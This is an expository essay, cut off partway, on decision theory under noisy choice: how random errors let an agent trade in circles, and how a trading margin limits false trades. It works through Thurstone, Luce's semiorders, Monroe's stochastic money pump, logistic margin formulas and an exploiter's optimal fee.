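# How large a trading margin protects an agent whose choices are noisy

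## How can random errors make an agent trade in a circle?

A trading margin is the smallest apparent gain for which an agent will swap what it holds for something else. An agent with no margin swaps whenever the offered item looks even slightly better than the one it holds. An agent with a margin of 5 swaps only if the offered item looks better by at least 5. The margin is measured in the units of the agent's own values, which can be thought of as money.

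An agent that compares the same two items twice may reach two different answers. This variation, called choice noise, sometimes makes the worse item look better. If the agent then swaps, it makes a false trade, which is an accepted exchange whose true gain is zero or negative. The true gain is the difference between the items by the agent's underlying values, minus any fee. A run of false trades can bring the agent back to the item it started with, poorer by the fees it paid. A margin makes this rarer because a small error no longer triggers a swap, but it also blocks exchanges that would have helped a little. The right width depends on the size and kind of noise, whether the agent is a person, a trading program or a language model that samples its answers.

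In the simplest setting, the agent holds one item and someone offers it another, perhaps for a fee. The agent estimates its gain as g + ε, where g is the true gain and ε is the error, and accepts if the estimate is positive. Whether the agent can trade in a circle depends on where ε comes from and, even more, on whether it changes between offers.

### Circles with and without noise

In the classic example of circular trading, the agent chooses without random error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. She enters a shop with stamp A. The dealer sells her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, at 10 cents each time, so she ends up with stamp A again and 30 cents less. The dealer can then repeat the same offers. Her accepted exchanges form a preference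 cycle, a series that ends where it began, and the dealer's series of offers is a money pump. The encyclopedia traces the idea to F. P. Ramsey. The money pump is the best-known argument that rational preferences must be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

The dealer succeeds every time because the collector's ranking is circular. A noisy agent with an orderly ranking can also trade in a circle if its errors happen to lead it back to the item it started with. An observer who sees only one trip around the circle cannot tell the two cases apart, which has made real circular preferences hard to establish. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examined Amos Tversky's influential 1969 data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals with supposedly intransitive preferences, and concluded that unambiguous evidence was still lacking. Some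 circles may well have other causes, such as judging each pair of items by a different feature, and a margin works differently against those.

Nobody seems to doubt that human choice is noisy. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, describes the random component of choices between gambles as large. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why choices in a data set can look random: different people choose differently when they face the same problem, and one person chooses differently when they face the same problem again. Only the second is choice noise. If people's tastes differ but each person's are firm, a dealer could not lead any of them in a circle.

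### Four models of a noisy choice

In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value plus a random error, and the agent picks the option with the highest total. Suppose an agent values tea at 6 and coffee at 5. If this morning's errors are −0.8 for tea and +0.7 for coffee, the totals are 5.2 and 5.7, and the agent picks coffee.

A Fechnerian error, named after the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner, applies to the difference between two options rather than to each option separately. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) gives the general form, in which the probability of choosing x over y is f((u(x) − u(y))/λ), where u is the underlying value, f is a symmetric function that rises from 0 to 1, and λ is the difficulty of the choice. As λ grows, the probability moves towards one half. Errors are most common when the two options are close in value. For example, with the common logistic form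 of f and λ = 1, an agent choosing between an apple worth 11 and a pear worth 10 picks the pear 27% of the time. When it chooses between the pear and a melon worth 13, it picks the pear less than 5% of the time.

An agent that trembles chooses at random with some fixed probability and otherwise chooses correctly. If it trembles one time in ten and is then equally likely to pick either of two options, it takes the worse one 5% of the time. This rate is the same however much the options differ in value, whether the choice is between a pear and an apple or a pear and a house.

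Under random preference, the agent draws a complete ranking of the options on each occasion and follows it without error. A diner may rank curry above soup on seven evenings in ten and soup above curry on the rest, and always order the dish ranked first that evening. This diner never pays 6 for a soup that is also on the menu for 5, because none of the possible rankings puts the more expensive listing first. An agent with Fechnerian error or trembles would sometimes pay the higher price.

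Researchers have not settled which of these models fits people best. *Stochastic Models in Experimental Economics* (Monroe, 2018) reviews two decades of tests on choices between gambles. The tremble alone came last in several of them, since people err more on close choices. Whether Fechnerian error or random preference did better varied between studies. Random preference has difficulty explaining why a few subjects in nearly every experiment choose an option that is worse in every respect. Adding a small tremble is one way to account for these choices, and in a 2002 study by Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden the estimated tremble shrank as subjects got more practice. In Wilcox's comparison, a Fechnerian model called contextual utility predicted new choices best. Its noise grows with the range of prizes at stake, so a one-dollar error is much less surprising when the prizes run to $100 than when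 they run to $2.

### From an error on each item to an error in the comparison

An agent that misjudges each item separately makes a larger error in the comparison than in either judgement. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, worked this out in 1927, starting from the observation that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples on different occasions gives different verdicts. He inferred that the perceived quality of each sample fluctuates, and he took the fluctuations to be normal. If the two items have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and their fluctuations have correlation r, the difference between them has standard deviation

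√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

If the errors on the two items are independent and have the same standard deviation σ, the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation s of √2 × σ, or about 1.41σ. The same factor appears in the simplest version of Thurstone's law. For example, suppose an agent misjudges each item with a standard deviation of 1, and the two items really differ by 1. Then s is about 1.41, and the agent prefers the worse item 24% of the time. Forgetting the factor, which is easy to do, would give 16%.

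Thurstone also saw that the two errors need not be independent. A judge in a generous mood overrates both samples, and the shared part of the error cancels when he compares them. Contrast has the opposite effect, because a very good sample can make its neighbour look worse than it is, which exaggerates the difference. Thurstone thought it safe to set the correlation r to zero for complex items such as handwriting.

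Economists more often give each item a Gumbel error, also called a type I extreme value error. The distribution is lopsided, with a long upper tail, and Lurkin, in *Binary choice*, motivates it as the approximate distribution of the maximum of many independent random quantities. It is attractive for modeling comparisons because the difference between two such errors follows the logistic distribution, which is symmetric and has a simple formula. Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, lists this as one of the Gumbel distribution's two useful features.

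The derivation is short. Let both errors have scale τ, and suppose the error on the offered item is t. The agent accepts if the error on the held item is below t + g, which has probability exp(−e^(−(t+g)/τ)). To get the overall chance of acceptance, multiply by the density of t, which is (1/τ) e^(−t/τ) exp(−e^(−t/τ)), and integrate over all t. Substituting z = e^(−t/τ) turns the integral into that of exp(−z(1 + e^(−g/τ))) from zero to infinity, and so

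P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/τ)).

This is the binary logit formula. The logistic error in the comparison has the same scale τ as the Gumbel errors on the items, but its standard deviation is √2 times as large, as in the normal case. A scale of τ corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.28τ in the Gumbel distribution and about 1.81τ in the logistic distribution.

The formula depends only on the ratio g/τ. As Lurkin points out, multiplying every value and every error by the same positive number doesn't change any choice. So a margin of 2 is wide or narrow only relative to the noise scale.

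### Errors that last and errors that change

None of these distributions is enough to produce a circle. If the agent's error on each item stays the same from one offer to the next, each item has one apparent value, and the agent swaps only for an item whose apparent value is higher. To return to A by way of B and C, the apparent value would have to rise three times and finish where it began, so no circle can occur, with or without fees. The agent can still make false trades, because the item with the highest apparent value may not be the best one. But it never repeats a mistake, and with n items it swaps at most n − 1 times.

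An agent can trade in a circle when its errors change at every offer. Suppose items A, B and C are each worth exactly 10, each swap costs 0.2, and the agent starts with A. At the first offer, A looks worth 9.6 and B 10.3, so the agent swaps. At the second, B looks worth 9.8 and C 10.1, so it swaps again. At the third, C looks worth 9.9 and A 10.4, so it swaps back to A, having paid 0.6 in total. After the fee, the three swaps appeared to gain 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, but each one actually lost 0.2. If the errors had stayed fixed, with A at 9.6, B at 10.3 and C at 10.1, the agent would have swapped A for B and refused every later offer.

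An agent tends to accept an item when it happens to overrate that item. By the next offer the error has gone, and the agent is ready to trade the item away. Remembering a valuation, instead of forming a new one for each offer, can therefore protect the agent.

In the extreme case of changing errors, the three items are so close in value, or the noise is so large, that each choice between two items is effectively a coin flip. Three independent flips have eight equally likely outcomes. Six of these give an ordinary ranking, in which one item wins both its comparisons, one wins one and one wins none. In the other two, every item wins exactly once, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. A quarter of such sets of judgements are therefore circular, even though the agent has no circular preference.

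This rate is for sets of judgements, and a trader succeeds slightly less often. A trader who offers B for A, then C for B, then A for C needs all three flips to go one particular way, which has a one in eight chance. Asking the agent about its preferences beforehand does not help the trader, because the agent will judge again when the real offers arrive.

Circles are less common when the agent has a definite ranking, but they still occur. Suppose C is better than B by one noise scale, and B is better than A by one noise scale, with logistic error and no fees. The agent judges B above A 73% of the time, C above B 73% of the time, and C above A 88% of the time. The circle A to B to C to A requires two likely judgements and one unlikely one, so its probability is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6.4%. The opposite circle requires one likely judgement and two unlikely ones, and has the same probability.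 The two are equal because the odds of each judgement under logistic error are e^(g/τ), and the true gains round a circle add up to zero, so the odds multiply to one. Together, about 13% of all sets of judgements are circular, half the coin-flip rate. With gaps of three noise scales instead of one, the figure drops below half a percent.

### Monroe's stochastic money pump

An agent can trade in a circle in just two exchanges if one of the items is money. Monroe's "stochastic money pump" uses a lottery ticket that pays 10 or 100 with equal chances. A risk-neutral subject values the ticket at its average payout, 55. An experimenter who knows the subject's values and noise exactly offers to sell the ticket for 55.50. If the subject buys, the experimenter offers to buy it back for 54.50. A subject who accepts both offers ends up with no ticket and 1 poorer.

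Monroe imagines three subjects and adjusts their noise so that they behave alike. Beth has a contextual Fechnerian error, with a noise scale of 0.015 times the prize range of 90, or 1.35. Buying the ticket at 55.50 is a mistake of 0.50, and the logit formula puts her chance of buying it anyway at 1/(1 + e^(0.50/1.35)), or 0.408. Selling at 54.50 is also a mistake of 0.50 and has the same probability. Cate trembles 81.6% of the time and picks evenly when she does, so her chance of a wrong choice is half of 0.816, again 0.408. Amy's tastes vary between occasions, though she is risk neutral on average. With probability 0.408 she is risk-loving enough to value the ticket above 55.50, and with the same probability she is risk-averse enough to value it below 54.50. For each subject, the pair of trades goes through with probability 0.408 × 0.408, or about 0.167.

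Besides the one pass in six in which Beth completes the circle, there is a probability of 0.242 that she buys the ticket and keeps it, which leaves her 0.50 worse off than if she had never traded. Adding the two outcomes, she loses about 0.29 on average each time the experimenter approaches her. She loses more if the experimenter can repeat an offer she has refused and she judges it afresh each time. Each sale or buy-back then takes about two and a half offers on average, so about five offers extract one unit, and the experimenter can continue until Beth's money runs out. The stamp dealer needed a customer with circular preferences, but a patient experimenter can exploit Beth even though her most likely answer to every offer is the right one.

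The three subjects are indistinguishable only at these prices. If the experimenter used 60 and 50 instead, Beth's mistakes would have to be ten times as large. Her chance of making each one would fall to 0.024, and both trades would go through about once in 1,700 attempts. Cate's chance would still be 0.167, and she would lose 10 instead of 1.

Monroe can count the pair of trades as a loss for Beth and Cate, but not for Amy. The ticket was worth 55 to Beth and Cate throughout, so each of them lost 0.50 of value by buying it and another 0.50 by selling it, which matches the money each lost. Amy has no fixed valuation. She valued the ticket above 55.50 when she bought it and below 54.50 when she sold it, so each trade was a gain by her taste at the time. In the model, these gains add up to make her better off, even though she handed over 1 unit and received nothing.

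Monroe takes this as a reason to reject random preference as a guide to welfare, however well it fits the data. A theory that is to say what people ought to do should at least count someone as worse off when a trader has stripped them of their assets. He adds a second argument, about correcting mistakes. In an experiment by Chu and Chu in 1990, the experimenters traded against subjects who had made inconsistent choices, and after fewer than two such losses on average the inconsistencies disappeared. Fechnerian error and trembles make sense of this, since there is a right choice for the subject to move towards. Under random preference each of Amy's choices was already the best one by her taste at the time, and the theory gives no hint as to which of them she should change. (A later experiment that Monroe also cites was less tidy, with old anomalies fading and new ones appearing.)

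The verdict seems a little hard on random preference. People buy umbrellas in the rain and sell them cheaply in the sun, and it would be odd to call either trade an error when their needs have changed. Amy's case is different because only her mood has changed, and it will change back. This distinction has only a modest practical effect on the study of margins. Defining the true gain g, and therefore a false trade, requires a valuation that stays fixed while the errors vary. Fechnerian error and tremble supply one. With random preference, the analyst must first choose one, such as Amy's average taste, and her departures from it then count as errors like Beth's.

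### Luce's threshold and the trading margin

The idea that a difference must reach a certain size before it counts predates this work on money pumps and noise. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected that the standard theory of preference requires people to tell apart any two levels of value, however close, which they cannot do. In his example, which Suzuki (2010) quotes in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The first of 401 cups contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five cubes. The drinker cannot taste the difference between any cup and the next and is indifferent between them, but he still prefers the first cup to the last.

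Indifference is therefore not transitive, though strict preference still is. Luce called such a ranking a semiorder. Scott and Suppes later proved that a ranking of finitely many options is a semiorder exactly when there are a function u and a fixed threshold δ > 0 such that x is better than y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ. An agent that swaps only for options it strictly prefers raises u by more than δ each time, so it can never return to an option it gave up.

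The rule doesn't specify what the agent does when the difference falls inside the threshold. An agent who notices no difference between two cups may take that as a reason to keep the one he has, or as a reason to swap, since he seems to have nothing to lose. If he swaps each time, he can go from the first cup to the last in 400 exchanges without objecting to any of them. He then holds a coffee with five cubes, compares it with the one he started from, and will pay to have the old one back. This completes a circle in which only the final step involved a preference. If he instead keeps his cup when he notices no difference, he refuses the second cup and stays with the coffee he likes.

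A trading margin makes an agent refuse exchanges whose apparent gain is small, but it does not protect against every sequence of small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs the coffee-cup example with a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a person wears a device with 1,001 settings, each imperceptibly more painful than the last, and receives $10,000 every time he advances the dial by one. He ends up in such agony that he would gladly return all the money to get back to zero. A margin would not have stopped him, because at every step he could see the money but could not feel the extra pain, so the apparent gain was close to the full $10,000.

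Luce's threshold also differs from a trading margin in having no randomness. It describes a limit on what the agent can tell apart, and it gives the same answer every time; Luce himself, in a passage that Suzuki quotes, offered it as a non-statistical counterpart of the "just noticeable difference" of psychophysics. Thurstone had traced the just noticeable difference back to inconsistency between one occasion and the next. A trading margin keeps Luce's form, puts the inconsistency back, and treats the size of the threshold as something to choose. The agent accepts when g + ε is at least m, and with logistic error the chance of acceptance becomes

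P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g − m)/τ)).

For Beth, whose noise scale is 1.35, a margin of 1 cuts the chance of each mistake from 0.408 to 0.248 and the chance that she completes the circle from 0.167 to 0.061. If an honest seller offers her the same ticket for 54.20, a true gain of 0.80, the margin also cuts her chance of taking it, from 0.64 to 0.46.

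## How large must the margin be to stop cycles caused by noise?

Every preference cycle contains at least one false trade. The true gains from the trades in a cycle add up to zero, less any fees, so at least one of them must be zero or negative. A margin that stops every false trade therefore stops every cycle.

Suppose A, B and C are worth 10, 12 and 13, and each swap costs 0.2. Going from A to B gains 1.8, going from B to C gains 0.8, and going from C back to A loses 3.2. An agent with a margin of 5 makes these swaps only if its errors are at least 3.2, 4.2 and 8.2, respectively. These minimums add up to 15.6, which is three times the margin plus the fees, and the sum would be the same whatever the items were worth. The errors around any cycle must therefore average at least the margin, m, so whether the agent can complete a cycle depends on how large its errors get.

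### Noise with a limit

Suppose the error in a comparison never exceeds b. A trade with no real gain then appears to gain at most b, so an agent with a margin above b refuses all such trades. A margin of exactly b also prevents cycles, except when the items are equal in value, there is no fee and every error is exactly b. In that case the agent can trade in a cycle, but it loses nothing.

A margin above b also limits how often the agent trades. Each exchange it accepts has a true gain of at least m − b, so the value of its holding rises by at least that much every time. If the best item is worth R more than the worst, the agent makes at most

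R / (m − b)

exchanges, however many offers it receives. With values between 0 and 50 and errors of at most 2, a margin of 3 allows no more than 50 swaps, and a margin of 2.5 no more than 100.

Optimisation researchers use the same argument. Direct search improves a solution by trying points near it, and many versions accept a new point only if it beats the old one by a minimum amount that depends on the current step size. *Direct-search methods in the year 2025* (2024) uses this requirement to put an upper limit on the number of steps the search needs. Versions that accept any improvement, however small, must instead ensure convergence by restricting which points they try.

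The bound b applies to the comparison, and an agent that misjudges each item by up to 1 can misjudge the difference by up to 2. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (Qian, Yu and Zhou, 2013) studies such a case. Its algorithm holds a string of zeros and ones, flips some bits at random, and keeps the new string if the number of ones appears to have risen by at least a set threshold. The algorithm sometimes miscounts a string by one, and it recounts both strings at each step. It never accepts a string with fewer ones if the threshold is 2, but with a threshold of 1 it sometimes does, when it undercounts the old string and overcounts the new one. By the paper's formula, if half of all counts are wrong and the old string has 50 ones out of 100, an algorithm with a threshold of 1 accepts about 6% of new strings that have 49 ones.

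With a threshold of 2, the algorithm cannot finish without noise. When the string is one bit short of perfect, the only remaining improvement is worth 1, and the algorithm accepts it only if noise exaggerates the gain.

Errors have no limit in the logit model. Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, finds this unconvincing because it leaves even a hopelessly bad option some chance of being chosen. In Horan's own model, the agent first discards every option that is clearly worse than another, then picks among the rest with probabilities proportional to their values, so it only confuses options that are close in value. A language model whose sampler discards all but the most likely tokens works in a similar way. A designer who can build in a cut-off like this can get the guarantee. If the limit is only a guess from past behaviour, the largest error seen so far is a poor estimate of b, since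 a longer record would probably contain a larger one.

### Noise without a limit

Logistic and normal errors can be arbitrarily large, so no finite margin rules out a cycle. A margin can still make one unlikely over a given number of offers, T. A false trade requires an error of at least m, because the true gain contributes nothing or less. The chance of at least one such error in T offers is at most T times the chance at a single offer. If each error is fresh, this holds however cleverly the dealer chooses the offers, and since every cycle contains a false trade,

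P(cycle within T offers) ≤ T × P(ε ≥ m).

Suppose the agent will tolerate a chance of α. With logistic noise, P(ε ≥ m) is 1/(1 + e^(m/τ)). Setting T times this equal to α gives m = τ ln(T/α − 1), and since T/α is usually large,

m ≈ τ ln(T/α).

With normal noise of standard deviation s, the corresponding margin is

m = s Φ⁻¹(1 − α/T),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For a tolerated chance of 1%, the two formulas give these margins:

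| Offers | Logistic noise | The same, in standard deviations | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9τ | 3.8 | 3.1s |
| 1,000 | 11.5τ | 6.3 | 4.3s |
| 1,000,000 | 18.4τ | 10.2 | 5.6s |

The required margin grows slowly with the number of offers. Under logistic noise, each tenfold increase in offers adds 2.3τ to the margin. Under normal noise, each tenfold increase adds less, and the amount shrinks as the number of offers grows.

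These margins are generous protection against cycles, because they hold the chance of even one false trade to 1%, and a cycle takes at least two. If a dealer offers two equally valuable items back and forth 1,000 times without a fee, an agent with a margin of 11.5τ has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of accepting twice and so completing a cycle. The stricter standard is still useful, because the agent can lose value in a false trade whether or not a second one brings it back to the start.

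An agent that does not know how many offers to expect can raise its margin as they arrive. If the margin at offer number t is τ ln(π²t²/(6α)), the chance of an error large enough to cause a false trade at that offer is below 6α/(π²t²). Over an endless series of offers, these chances add up to no more than α, because the sum of 1/t² is π²/6. For α = 1%, the margin starts at 5.1τ and reaches 18.9τ at the thousandth offer. This agent has at least a 99% chance of never making a false trade, but the gain it requires before trading grows with each offer.

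### Why the tail matters

The table gives quite different margins for logistic and normal errors, though a designer who had recorded a few hundred choices would struggle to tell the two distributions apart. A logistic error exceeds one standard deviation 14% of the time, and a normal error 16%. For two standard deviations, the figures are 2.6% and 2.3%.

For 1,000 offers, the normal formula gives a margin of 4.3 standard deviations. A normal error exceeds this margin once in 100,000 comparisons, and a logistic error more than 40 times as often. If the designer assumes normal noise but the noise is logistic, the chance of at least one such error in 1,000 offers is about 35% instead of the intended 1%. It seems wise to use the logistic formula unless there is a specific reason to trust the normal one.

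Noise with heavier tails than the logistic distribution can require a much larger margin. With Cauchy noise, a standard example of very heavy tails, the margin for 1,000 offers and a 1% chance is about 32,000 times the noise scale, which is so large that the agent would hardly trade at all.

Widening the margin removes only deliberate trades, so it doesn't protect against trembles. When an agent trembles, it accepts or refuses without comparing the items, so there is no apparent gain to check against the margin. If it trembles at 2% of offers and then accepts or refuses with equal probability, it accepts 1% of all offers by accident, whether the margin is 5 or 5 million. These accidents are just as frequent when the loss is large.

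### How often does the agent accept an equal item?

When the offered item is worth exactly as much as the held one, the logistic formula for a noisy agent with a margin becomes

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(m/τ)).

The chance is 50% with no margin, 4.7% at 3τ and 0.7% at 5τ.

The formula comes from work on a different problem. Statisticians who study paired comparisons, such as taste tests, often use the Bradley–Terry model, in which item i beats item j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), where πᵢ and πⱼ are the strengths of the items. The model has no room for a judge who declares a tie. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper added one in 1967, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model* gives their formula:

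P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + θπⱼ), with θ = e^η.

Here η is a threshold of perception. Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges cannot detect small differences and declare a tie when the observed difference falls below the threshold, as Chen, Yang and colleagues recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). Rao and Kupper's formula becomes the one for a trading margin when each strength is written as e^(u/τ), where u is the item's value, and θ as e^(m/τ). Glenn and David had put a similar threshold into Thurstone's normal model in 1960, according to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026).

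A judge can pick either item or declare a tie, whereas a trader keeps its item unless the offered one wins. With a margin of 3τ and two equal items, a Rao–Kupper judge declares a tie about 90% of the time and picks each item about 5% of the time, so a trader would swap about 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues, who wanted to train language models on tied judgements, assumed that equal items tie half the time. This gives θ = 3, or a margin of 1.1τ, at which a trader would accept one equal item in four.

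Some rules for declining close calls protect much less than a margin does. In a model that Davidson proposed in 1970, the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. If equal items tie half the time, the trader accepts an equal item a quarter of the time under both Davidson's rule and Rao and Kupper's margin. But when the offered item is worse by six noise scales, the margin cuts the chance of acceptance by two thirds compared with an agent that never declares a tie, while Davidson's rule cuts it by only 9%. This is because the margin lowers the chance of every bad trade, and Davidson's rule mostly affects pairs that are nearly equal.

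Economists studying inertia have derived the same curve. *Strategic Inertia and Institutional Change* (Eshaghi Gordji, Berahman and Eshaghi, 2026) models people who choose by the logit rule but pay a fixed cost whenever they leave their default action. This cost takes the place of m in the formula. In the model, the tax on the default that makes the two actions equally likely does not depend on how noisy people are. Likewise, an agent with margin m accepts half the time when the true gain equals m, whatever its noise scale. The noise scale determines how often it accepts offers whose true gain is well below m.

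### Dealers who ask again

Suppose a dealer tries to lead an agent around a circle of three items and gives up at the first refusal. Under logistic noise, the dealer has the best chance of completing the circle when the items have equal value and there is no fee. Making one step more attractive makes another less attractive by at least as much, and because the logarithm of the logistic curve is concave, this never raises the product of the three acceptance chances. The dealer's chance of completing the circle is therefore at most the cube of the chance that the agent accepts an item of equal value, which comes to one in eight with no margin and about one in 9,400 with a margin of 3τ.

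The protection is much weaker if the dealer can repeat a refused offer and the agent judges it afresh. Each step then takes 1 + e^(m/τ) offers on average, so the full circle takes

3 × (1 + e^(m/τ))

offers. That is 6 offers with no margin, 63 at 3τ and about 450 at 5τ. The margin of 3τ made the one-shot circle more than a thousand times rarer, but it makes the patient dealer wait only about ten times as long. A dealer who makes one offer per second needs seven and a half minutes against a margin of 5τ, and about three and a half days against 11.5τ.

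The philosophical literature also uses repeated offers, but against agents with circular preferences. Such an agent, if it knows the whole scheme in advance, can escape the ordinary money pump by accepting the first trade and refusing the second. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a version in which the exploiter repeats refused offers, up to three offers in total, and looking ahead no longer protects the agent. The noisy agent has a consistent ranking, and the dealer can exploit it without such a scheme by waiting for its errors.

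### The exploiter's best fee

A circle without fees costs the agent nothing, so an exploiter has to charge something. A fee f lowers the apparent gain just as a margin does, and the agent accepts an otherwise equal item with probability 1/(1 + e^((m + f)/τ)). The exploiter's average take per offer is

f / (1 + e^((m + f)/τ)).

A tiny fee earns little each time, and a large one drives the agent away. To find the best fee, set the derivative to zero, which gives (f/τ − 1) e^((m + f)/τ) = 1. Multiplying both sides by e^(−1 − m/τ) produces

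(f/τ − 1) e^(f/τ − 1) = e^(−1 − m/τ).

The unknown now appears both as a factor and in the exponent, and the Lambert function W was made for equations of this kind: W(x) is the number w for which w·e^w = x. So the best fee is τ(1 + W(e^(−1 − m/τ))). Substituting it back gives the most the exploiter can take per offer, on average:

τ W(e^(−1 − m/τ)).

*Solving Share Equations in Logit Models Using the LambertW Function* (Aravindakshan and Ratchford, 2011) derives the general version for a monopolist whose customers choose by the logit rule. The exploiter is such a monopolist who has no production costs and sells a product worth nothing to the customer.

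| Margin | Best fee | Chance of acceptance | Take per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28τ | 22% | 0.278τ |
| 3τ | 1.02τ | 1.8% | 0.018τ |
| 5τ | 1.00τ | 0.25% | 0.0025τ |

As the margin grows, the exploiter's best fee stays slightly above one noise scale, τ, while the chance that the agent accepts falls sharply. W(x) is close to x for small x, so once the margin is a few noise scales wide, each additional τ of margin cuts the exploiter's take by a factor of about e, or 2.7.

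Beth, the buyer of lottery tickets in Monroe's stochastic money pump, has a noise scale τ of 1.35. The experimenter charged her 0.50 above or below the ticket's value and earned about 0.20 per offer. A fee of 1.73 would have earned 0.38 per offer, even though Beth would have refused it nearly four times out of five. With a margin of 3τ, or about 4, she would lose at most 0.024 per offer, so an experimenter would need at least 41 offers on average to extract one unit.

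The result also covers exploiters who offer inferior goods, with or without fees. An item that is worse than the held one by some amount has the same effect on the agent's choice as a fee of that size. The agent's average loss per offer is therefore at most τW(e^(−1 − m/τ)), whatever anyone offers.

Under normal noise, the average loss is even smaller when the margin is wide. With a margin of three standard deviations of the noise, an exploiter can gain at most 0.00015 standard deviations per offer. If the noise is logistic with the same standard deviation, the limit is about six times as high. For an agent that trembles, the only limit is its whole wealth, because the exploiter can raise the fee without making the agent less likely to accept.

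### Certainty, a small chance, or a small loss

How large the margin must be depends on what the agent is trying to secure. Certainty costs a margin of b when errors have a known limit, and is unattainable otherwise. A small chance of any false trade over T offers costs τ ln(T/α) under logistic noise. A small expected loss is cheaper. If the agent accepts an average loss of up to ℓ per offer, solving the exploiter's formula for m gives

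m = τ ln(τ/ℓ) − τ − ℓ.

A margin of 3.6τ limits the average loss to a hundredth of a noise scale per offer, and a margin of 5.9τ limits it to a thousandth. Over 1,000 offers, an agent with the 5.9τ margin loses on average at most one noise scale in total, even if every offer comes from an exploiter who has worked out the ideal fee. An agent with the 11.5τ margin would lose at most 0.004 noise scales over the same offers, but its margin is nearly twice as wide and blocks many more good exchanges. At 11.5τ, Beth would need an apparent gain of 15.5 to buy a ticket worth 55, so at a price of 39.50 she would be equally likely to buy or refuse it.

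The expected-loss standard seems the most sensible of the three for ordinary trades. The small-chance standard treats a false trade that costs a cent the same as one that costs a fortune, so it requires a wide margin against mistakes that barely matter. The small-chance standard makes more sense when the agent cannot undo an exchange, or when a single bad one would be ruinous. The weakness of the expected-loss standard is that the average loss can be small even when a rare large loss is possible. Under logistic noise this is a minor worry, since the chance of a loss falls exponentially with its size. But it is another reason to find out whether the agent trembles before relying on any of these formulas.

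### Why the agent must refuse

All of this assumes that the agent keeps what it has when the apparent gain is below the margin. Luce's coffee drinker could be led from one cube of sugar to five if he swapped whenever he noticed no difference, and a dealer can make money from an agent that swaps in the same way.

An agent of this kind, with a threshold of 5 and no noise, holds an item worth 100. A dealer offers it one worth 96, then 92, and so on down to 60, and the agent accepts all ten swaps because each item is within 5 of the last. The dealer then offers the original item back for 34. The agent accepts because this is a gain of 6, and it has paid 34 to end up where it started. A wider threshold would only have helped the dealer, by allowing larger steps. An agent that refuses ties would have turned down the first offer.

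Even a careful agent can trade in a circle. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who likes sweet coffee but cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, this drinker chooses the one with less sugar for the sake of health. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. So the drinker trades one lump for three, three for two, and two for one, with a good reason each time. If the drinker had refused every swap that didn't noticeably improve the taste, the trading would have stopped at three lumps.

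A dealer can find a suitable series of small steps whenever the range of items is dense enough. Even if one item is clearly better than another, they can then be connected by a chain of items in which no neighbours are clearly different. Horan calls this the Sorites property, after the paradox of the heap of sand. In Horan's model, the agent chooses at random between such neighbours, so it too would move down the chain, although its errors have a limit.

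When choices are noisy, an agent that swaps unless the offered item looks worse by at least m behaves as if its margin were −m, and the exploiter's formula still applies. If that threshold is 3τ, the exploiter's best take is 1.56τ per offer, about 87 times the 0.018τ it could take from an agent with a margin of 3τ. The exploiter is then like a shop whose customers are keen to buy. *An exact pricing algorithm for revenue maximization under the logit demand function* (Nayeem, Abbaas and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under reasonable assumptions, such a seller should charge less than the price at which half the customers accept. Here the agent would accept a fee of 3τ half the time, and the best fee is 2.56τ.

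Economists who study incomplete preferences reached the same rule without assuming any noise. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley considers people who cannot rank some options because they cannot reduce their uncertainty to a single set of probabilities. His inertia assumption is that they leave the status quo only for something they prefer to it. According to *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), he introduced this assumption to prevent series of inconsistent choices. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that people can protect themselves from harm by keeping what they have unless an offer is unambiguously better.

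Mandler adds that anyone who follows this policy will ask more to sell a thing than they would pay to buy it. Behavioural economists usually call this gap an anomaly, but Mandler regards it as a result of rational caution. A trading margin of m produces the same kind of gap, 2m wide. With a margin of 3τ, Beth has an even chance of buying the ticket at 50.95 and an even chance of selling it at 59.05, although it is worth 55 to her throughout.

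## What share of good exchanges does a larger margin give up?

With a margin of 3τ, Beth turns down a lottery ticket priced at 52 about two times out of three, although it is worth 55 to her. The size of the loss from such refusals depends on what one measures.

The forgone share by number is the fraction of beneficial exchanges that the agent refuses. The forgone share by value is the fraction of their combined true gain that it misses. Suppose an agent with a margin of 5 meets four good offers, worth 1, 2, 7 and 30. It refuses the first two, so it forgoes half of the exchanges but only 3 of the 40 units of value, or 7.5%.

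### A buyer, a seller and no noise

Suppose a seller's value for an item and a buyer's value for it are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A trade is beneficial if the buyer's value is higher, which happens half the time, and the gain g is the difference between the values. Small gains are more common than large ones, and the density of g is 1 − g. If the pair trades only when the gain is at least m, the share of beneficial trades it forgoes is the integral of 1 − g from 0 to m, divided by one half:

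forgone share by number = 2m − m².

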